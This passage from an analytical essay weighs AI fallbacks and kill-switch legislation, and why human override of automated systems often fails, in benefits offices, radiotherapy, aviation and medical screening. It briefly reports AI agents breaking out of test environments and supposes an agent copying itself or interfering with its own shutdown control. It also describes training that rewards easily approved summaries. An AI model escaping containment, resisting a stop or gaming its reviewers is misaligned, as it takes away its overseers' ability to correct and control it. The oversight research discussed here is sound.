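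Both papers are theoretical, and neither establishes how reversible AI adoption is in practice. But together they provide an economic version of the reply, in which an organisation has less reason to adopt AI slowly when it is better able to reverse the adoption.

### Cost, competition and vetoes

A full fallback would cancel the saving from automation, because the benefits office would still be paying all 13 handlers to decide claims by hand. It could instead keep four, who can decide 320 claims a day, and give up a little under a third of the saving in handlers' pay. If existing payments continue automatically during a stop, the four can decide the most urgent new claims while less urgent ones wait. They also have useful work on ordinary days. Deciding the cases of 20 claimants who refuse an automated decision and checking a random 50 automated decisions, as in the earlier examples, would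 take seven hours a day, which is nearly one full post.

Some systems do not justify even this reserve. In the table above, a stop is worth 2 when the chance of harm is 1% and 0.2 when it is 0.1%, so a reserve that costs 1 is worth having only in the first case. The reply is weakest for systems whose errors are small, rare and easy to correct, and its defenders can concede those cases without weakening their argument much.

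The problem of competition is harder to answer. Suppose that a firm saves 3% of its costs by giving up its fallback, and that each year there is a 5% chance of a fault serious enough to need it. The firm then has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without missing the fallback. Throughout that time it will look better run than a more cautious rival, which may go out of business before its caution proves justified. A rule that binds every firm removes the advantage, as when regulators require banks to plan how they would leave an important supplier. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that this is enough, because states compete too, and a government that fears falling behind other countries has its own reasons to relax the rule. On this point, the reply depends on governments keeping the rule in place, which it cannot ensure.

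The power to refuse can also stop automation that would have done good. If five bodies must each accept a system, and each independently blocks one good system in ten by mistake, only 59% of good systems get through. The expected value in the example then falls from 9 to about 5.3, even if the bodies catch every harmful system. Some of the bodies may also represent people whose jobs are at stake, so their errors will not be random.

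How serious this is depends on what each person can refuse. A claimant who refuses removes one claim from the system, while a duty manager who halts it for a day delays a thousand. A permanent veto over adoption is much more serious, since it prevents anyone from finding out whether the system works. The reply depends more on the smaller powers than on this veto. It is also compatible with a rule that a stop lapses unless somebody renews it on evidence, though such a rule would favour the system whenever evidence is slow to arrive.

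### Stronger demands

Some writers think that keeping a stop in reserve is not enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow with the amount of control they hand over. Their scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what a program does next, through systems that choose which tools to use, to agents that write and run new code. They oppose developing that last kind and favour agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

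The 1980 case supports keeping a human decision before an irreversible act, which is consistent with the reply. The disagreement is over agents whose individual actions are less final. The reply would allow even a fully autonomous agent if people could reliably stop it and do without it, whereas Mitchell and colleagues see the surrender of control as the source of the danger. Much depends on whether q can stay high as autonomy increases. An agent that can write and run any code might copy itself or interfere with the control meant to halt it, so its stop could become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable. If q fell below the break-even point, the reply would also rule out deployment. It would still allow a laboratory to build such an agent and study it in confinement, but Mitchell and colleagues would not.

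Others use refusal to mean not using AI at all. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, attributes AI's spread to hype and investment and calls "simply saying no" a viable option. She notes that users already struggle to turn AI off in email and search engines. Paris treats refusal as a way to resist AI's expansion. Those who make the reply share her complaint but would accept the expansion as long as people remain able to refuse.

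### Shutdown powers in Britain and the United States

In the UK, Parliament took up the question in a dispute over whether the state should hold an emergency stop. The dispute concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed that regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. A report to Parliament would be due within seven days.

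Labour MP Alex Sobel had the support of 11 other MPs from several parties, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI campaigned for the amendment, said publicly that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug".

The amendment is unusually detailed about how to make a stop work. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. In the earlier example, these measures would raise q. But the duties fall on data centre operators, and the clause does not require a hospital or a benefits office to keep another way of working. It therefore does little about S, and a minister who knew that hospitals could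 not cope without the system might hesitate to use the power.

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pressed for a similar power in the House of Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. Sobel was planning a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI. That bill would restrict what laboratories may build, which goes well beyond the reply.

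The UK government refused the shutdown power on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). They added that companies are responsible for making their products safe. Officials did not rule out narrower measures if they were proportionate.

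The point about other countries is strong against a switch meant to protect Britain from any rogue AI in the world. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the decision and thought a switch held by one country was unworkable without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. The point is weaker against Sobel's narrower case, in which a system in a British data centre is damaging British services. Turning that system off would help even if copies ran abroad, provided the copies weren't causing the damage.

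A different set of amendments would create something closer to a power of withdrawal. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes clauses from Baroness Lloyd of Effra that would let a minister order certain organisations to stop using or remove a British or foreign supplier's products if their use could threaten national security. The clauses are not specific to AI. The minister would normally have to consult first, and the organisation would have a reasonable period to remove the product, so the power is too slow for an emergency. But because the order goes to the user, it avoids some of the difficulty of reaching systems abroad.

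By October the government was preparing for AI incidents but had not taken the shutdown power. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the resulting government amendment to 19 October and gives its purpose as understanding how AI incidents occur and preventing repeats.

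Some critics thought the amendment went too far, and others thought it was too weak. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and have their models tested, with sanctions for those that refuse. This is a version of the veto objection. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all, and she blames regulatory friction. Those delays came before the new clause, so they do not show what effect it would have. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the clause too weak. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but he objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Reporting near misses would remain voluntary,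 and might not happen at all. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he would gain from stricter rules.

MPs debated the Bill in late November, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming" at the start of December. By then the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was urging other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he proposed, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, advises organisations to keep their own emergency shutdown for AI agents. That leaves the power to stop a system with the people closest to it, who may notice a fault first but also bear the immediate losses from halting.

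In the United States, legislators proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. In September 2026, TechRadar described the proposal as still at a very early stage.

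## The case that human override often fails when it is needed

A third group of critics doubts that a person who can stop an AI system will know when to do it, which both sides so far have mostly assumed. These critics agree that organisations need protection against faulty systems. But they argue that the people hired to provide it often miss the faults, sometimes overrule the system when it is right, and take the blame afterwards.

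Legislators still ask for human reviewers. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, US bills requiring a human in the loop became a significant trend that has continued into 2026. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, calls this a puzzle because she sees significant evidence that automation works well in health care, transport, finance and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

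### What policies expect of reviewers

The most detailed criticism concerns governments. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can avoid by having an official approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them. Another 14 emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

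Green's more important claim is that even a conscientious official with real authority often fails to improve the outcome. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts the extra detentions as harmful, but a judge who gives more weight to public safety might disagree. This evidence is therefore stronger on racial bias than on whether the judges' overrides were mistaken.

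Explaining the algorithm to officials doesn't reliably help either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong.

Many errors survived human review at Michigan's unemployment agency. Its MIDAS system accused claimants of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor. If they did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of the accusations without human review to be wrong, and 44% of those with it. The reviewers may have prevented many errors, but their cases may also have differed from the others before review, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the reviewers' contribution. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud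 decision.

### When overrides lower accuracy

Automation bias partly explains why human override fails. It can cause errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine's advice against other evidence. In the benefits office, a handler might pay a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it, or refuse an honest one because its fraud score is high, even though the payslips in the file support the claim.

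But a reviewer who resists the machine can also do damage. Suppose each decision is a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong answer makes it right and overruling a right answer makes it wrong. The system is right with probability a. The reviewer overrules a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Accuracy after review is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

and this is higher than a only if

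d/f > a/(1 − a)

To overrule more wrong answers than right ones, a reviewer of a system that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a given wrong answer as a given right one. If the system is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

The reviewers in the earlier cost example caught half of all errors and wrongly blocked 3% of correct decisions. They would raise a 90% accurate system to 92.3% but lower a 98% accurate one to about 96.1%. Review stops improving accuracy once the system is right about 94.3% of the time, and the reviewers' pay is an additional cost.

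*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did worse than AI alone when AI was better than people, but did better than either alone when people were better than AI. It also lost accuracy in decision tasks but did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

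These studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly tested systems much weaker than today's. Stronger systems could make it harder for people to add anything, though better displays of uncertainty could help. The comparison is also demanding. In the same data, people working with AI did better than people working alone, so an office that has used only human handlers could still gain from adding AI.

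A later trial tested whether training protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice. The trial was small and involved no patients, but it suggests that an AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have taken a course on using it.

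### The Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

People also stop paying attention to warnings that rarely matter. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine used conventional software rather than AI, but its operators had to decide whether to let an automated system continue, a choice that is now common with AI agents.

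When the machine detected a serious fault, it suspended treatment until the operator reset it completely. For lesser faults it only paused, and the operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before a reset became necessary. Pauses were routine. *The Operator Interface* reports that a therapist at one clinic described an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Some messages contained only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the codes. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her training had also given her the impression that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

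In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment, and the screen showed that she had received no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the same thing happened. *Accident Accounts*, on the ComputingCases website, describes four attempts after the first before the staff called a technician.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, which concerns a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, an experienced operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam, then quickly corrected the entry. Because of a software fault, a fast correction could leave the beam with its X-ray settings while another part of the machine moved into position for electrons. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also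 showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. She couldn't see or hear him because neither the video nor the audio monitor was working that day. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times his prescribed dose of 180 rads. He died from complications five months later.

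The operator had the authority to refuse to continue, but she lacked the information she needed. Her experience also misled her, since earlier pauses had caused nothing worse than inconvenience. Suppose that one pause in 10,000 signals real danger and that checking a pause properly takes ten minutes. Operators would then spend about 1,667 hours checking for each dangerous pause they found. A hospital should be willing to spend that time to save a life, but an operator with patients waiting mostly sees the delay. If the manufacturer could remove 99% of the harmless pauses, finding each dangerous one would take about 17 hours.

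Three weeks later, the same operator treated another man, made the same correction and saw the same code. This time the intercom was working, and she rushed in when she heard him moaning, but he too had received a fatal overdose. The prompt appeared only after the beam had fired, so it could not have prevented the first dose, however alert the operator was.

The centre's physicist then took the machine out of service. With the operator's help, he worked out that fast typing triggered the fault, which the manufacturer's engineers had failed to reproduce. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but separate hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner describe a similar remedy for the Therac-25, a circuit that would halt the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. The accidents are therefore evidence against relying on a "proceed"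 prompt, but they support automatic limits and a person's power to withdraw the machine.

### Losing track and losing skill

An operator may also have the information she needs but fail to make sense of it because she has only been watching. She has lost what researchers call "situation awareness", her perception and understanding of what is happening around her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) illustrates the problem with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board.

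Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the stall warning made this harder to recognise. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, as though lowering it had made things worse. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

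Two of the three pilots had mostly flown Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying by hand. Elish cites a journalist who suggested that lost skill was a main reason the pilots failed to recover. The French investigators also listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and their communication. One crash is not enough evidence to separate these causes. Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made flying much safer overall.

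The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because machines do it better, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. As the automation improves, that person gets less practice but is still left with the situations the designers could not handle. The benefits office lost skill when experienced handlers left, but Bainbridge's argument implies that the handlers who stay may lose skill too.

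Studies of pilots give some support to the claim that human override often fails when it is needed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

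*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that manual flying skills can also suffer. When 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach manually, long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The two groups also flew different aircraft and kept different schedules, so automation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that years of experience don't replace regular practice.

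In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss among doctors. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

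The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have missed more. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out every other difference between the groups. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and all 19 doctors were very experienced. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Either explanation would matter to a hospital that needs its doctors to work well when the system fails.

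### Who takes the blame

When a human check fails, the person who performed it is an obvious target for blame. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

Crootof and colleagues describe a US Navy case in which a human override made a system more dangerous. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified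 version of the system on its destroyers.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, because its accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Her argument is about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

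Green argues that agencies and suppliers can credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the operator when they don't, which helps explain why an organisation might keep paying for a check that doesn't work. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency in this position benefits even if the reviewer catches no errors, because her presence makes the system look safe enough to adopt.

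### The same problems with AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make these problems worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may take dozens of steps, use several tools and report on its own work, all faster than a person can follow. The user has to check the agent's work while doing her own, and repeated requests for approval wear her down.

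Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer less careful. The loop depends on developers treating approval as a sign of good work, so they could break it by independently checking a sample of approved actions.

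Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing so quickly that people may not have time to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so it shows more about how oversight of agents can fail than about how often it does.

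### Choosing the reviewer and the cases

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and reply that it describes badly designed review. Crootof and colleagues, who take no side on whether people or machines should decide, say regulators fall into the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both, but it can also combine their weaknesses.

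A person is more likely to help when she has information the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate. A claims handler who phones an employer about a disputed date can also improve on a system that is more accurate than she is overall.

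Green cites a case where human review worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. He treats this as an exception, since most studies find the opposite. But it is evidence that people can sometimes oversee a system competently, and it gives agencies a reason to test their own reviewers.

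### Keeping reviewers alert

One way to try to keep reviewers attentive is to plant known errors among the real cases and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not test the idea.

In laboratory studies, people searching images for a target miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of retraining with many targets and full feedback helped people when targets later became rare. The retraining made them readier to report a target, so it could also increase false stops. Judging a benefit claim is a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

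Testing reviewers with planted errors can take little staff time. Suppose the benefits office reviews all 1,000 daily claims and adds 20 false ones with known mistakes. At six minutes each, these take two hours a day, or 40 hours over 20 working days, during which reviewers see 400 planted errors. If they caught half, the office would know their detection rate to within about five percentage points and could use it to judge whether reviewing every case is worth the cost. The rate would cover only the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant. The office would also need a reliable way to remove the planted claims before they were paid.

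The office could also ask handlers to record their own decision before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used algorithmic advice, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as a way to avoid anchoring, where a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer she sees. But the handler must then decide the claim unaided, which loses most of the time the system could have saved her. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

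Regular work without the system addresses the loss of skill more directly. If the four handlers in the office's reserve each spent half a day a week on unaided claims, they would decide about 160 claims a week in 16 hours of work. If people err on 5% of claims and the system on 2%, this would add about five mistakes a week. The office could catch many of them by running the system on the same claims afterwards and checking disagreements, which would also test the system. The pilot studies support regular practice, but they do not show that half a day a week is enough.

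Breaks and rotation between tasks may reduce fatigue, but they require more trained staff, and people who rotate too often may not learn any one system well. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but warn that employers could use the data to monitor workers for other purposes. A handler who knows that managers count her overrides may override more often, including when she shouldn't.

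Reviewers' motivation also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline marks or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops explored what reviewers want and did not establish that the resulting designs catch more errors.

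### Refusal for reasons other than accuracy

Some reasons for keeping a person involved have little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators might want people to play, including explaining a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Unions often support human review to preserve jobs, according to Just Tech. A regulator might accept a slightly higher error rate for any of these reasons.

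Consent is an especially strong reason for human override when the decision concerns the person who refuses to let a machine make it. A claimant may want someone to hear her explanation before the office stops her payments, even if the machine is more likely to be right. Her refusal can get her that hearing without improving the average decision. But the person who hears her must be able to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues point out that having a person present a decision can make it seem more legitimate, even if the explanation that person gives has nothing to do with how the system reached it.

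It is also fair to hold supervisors accountable for leaving a system on if they can see the evidence and halt the system. A supervisor who can do neither is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent.

Green wants the main chance to reject an algorithm to come before it is used. Before using one for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or not use it. This process would catch some bad systems before they did harm, but it would also cause the delay that critics of human override complain about. It would not help an agency notice faults that appeared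 after approval.

### Where the three positions part

Part of the disagreement is about which form of stop capacity people mean. Critics of delay mainly object to prior approval, and Green's evidence is about people who judge individual predictions as the algorithm makes them. Both can therefore agree that a perfunctory approval step is a waste, but they disagree about what should replace it. The critics would let the system act, while Green would first ask whether the agency should use it at all. Defenders of refusal care most about emergency stops and withdrawal, which the experiments on individual decisions barely test. An office whose handlers cannot spot a wrong claim might still be able to switch off its system after complaints start to rise.

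They also disagree about whether a human reviewer improves the result and who should have to prove it. An agency can test whether the reviewer helps by planting errors or by comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases. Until it does, critics of delay would drop the reviewer, whereas Green would keep the algorithm out of use unless the agency could show that the reviewer and the algorithm work well together. A defender of refusal might keep an unproven reviewer if the harm would be irreversible, or if the person affected has a right to a human decision regardless of its accuracy.

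The last dispute is about whether people stay able to stop or replace a system when they seldom do so. This matters most to defenders of refusal, because an emergency stop or a fallback may go unused for years. The pilots' hand control held up better in one study than in the other, and the colonoscopy study covered only three months on either side of the change. None of these studies followed an organisation that kept a trained reserve for years and then had to rely on it. If skills fade quickly without practice, the cost of refusal must include regular work without the system.

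## Clinicians' review and patients' refusal in medicine

Human review adds little work in medicine when a clinician is already there. A family doctor who sees an AI system's suggestion during a consultation may need an extra minute to consider it. But if the patient could otherwise go home with the system's answer, requiring a doctor's opinion means another appointment, often with a specialist who has a long waiting list. Researchers have tested some of these checks in randomised trials, so there is evidence of their burden, which had to be guessed for the benefits office.

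### One radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). MASAI, a trial with about 106,000 women, compared this with a cheaper arrangement in which software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

*Screening performance and characteristics*, an earlier report from the trial, records 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. If a reading takes a minute, AI support saved the radiologists about 800 hours.

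*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that doctors detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a higher count alone does not prove that women benefit.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next round. Radiologists missed some of these at the screening, and others are new. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. The upper end of that range is below the 20% rise that the researchers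 had set as the most they would accept.

In the trial described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Chance could explain a gap of that size, although the headline refers to fewer missed cancers. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

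MASAI therefore supports part of the case against human override, since radiologists did much less work with no sign of worse results. It does not show that the second reader was useless, because the software both chose which mammograms needed two readers and helped radiologists spot cancers, and the trial can't separate these effects. In laboratory studies that Sánchez reviews, readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. MASAI's results include any such mistakes that happened in practice, which makes them more useful to a hospital than the accuracy of the software alone.

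As in the READY study of clinical audits, someone has to choose the threshold for sending a case to more human review, and the workload saved depends partly on that choice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists workload reductions from 38% to 63% in different studies and attributes them to that threshold rather than to the technology.

The saving could also make the software harder to withdraw. If a screening service cut its reading staff by 44% and later went back to double reading, the remaining staff would each have to do about 79% more readings. Lund University says that breast radiologists are already in short supply, so the service could not count on hiring replacements quickly.

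### Retinal screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that diagnoses this damage from photographs taken at a primary care office. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives the results for 900 patients. The software detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

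Based on this trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system to diagnose without a clinician's interpretation, the first such authorisation in the United States. If the software detects disease, the patient sees an eye specialist, who can identify a false alarm. If it detects none, the patient can go home without a specialist looking at the photographs, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next examination.

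Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) measured how requiring a specialist to see every patient affects clinic productivity, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. Their trial, B-PRODUCTIVE, ran at a retina clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and far more patients than they could see. All eligible patients had an AI examination. On randomly chosen days, those with a clear result could finish their visit without seeing a specialist, while on the other days everybody saw one.

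| | AI result could end the visit | Specialist saw everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic days | 51 | 54 |
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Diabetes patients seen by a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Diabetes patients who finished with AI alone | 331 | 0 |
| Diabetes patients completed per specialist hour, averaged over days | 1.59 | 1.14 |

On days when the AI result could end the visit, the clinic completed 40% more visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour than on other days, and about 20% more visits counting all patients. Specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, and the whole gain came from the 331 patients who no longer needed to see a specialist.

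The trial also allows a rough estimate of how much disease the clinic missed by not having specialists see the 331 patients the software sent home. Measured against human graders, the software caught 93.9% of disease and correctly cleared 84.0% of patients without it. Those rates imply that about six of the 331 had the disease. On ordinary days the specialists saw 3.36 patients an hour, so seeing all 331 would have taken them about 100 hours. They would have examined about 55 people for each missed case, even if they had caught all six. The same estimate implies that about a fifth of the trial's participants had the disease, so if the people still waiting were similar, 55 of them would have included about 11 cases.

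This trial gives critics of human override their best evidence from medicine, because the specialists' time had another valuable use. But the result depends on there being a queue. In a clinic with unfilled appointments, the software would save specialists' time without getting more people examined. The trial also covered only one disease in one health system, and the software suits only patients with no symptoms or history of diabetic eye disease. Several of the researchers work for institutions with no product to sell, but at least one is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the system.

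Delay can also do harm, because patients who have to wait may never see a specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes the ACCESS trial, in which young people with diabetes either had an AI eye examination during a regular diabetes visit or got a referral and some education. All of the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those in the first group with an abnormal result, 64% went on to see an eye-care provider, again compared with 22% of the second group. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended their referral if they heard the AI-supported result at once, and 39.6% if they had to wait for a human grader.

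*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking the clinician out also removes a source of feedback. A clinic could recover some of that feedback by having a human grader review a random sample of clear results later. The photographs stay on file, so no patient has to wait for this check.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether it can phase out doctors' approval of prescription renewals. In January 2026, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system handles renewal requests. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

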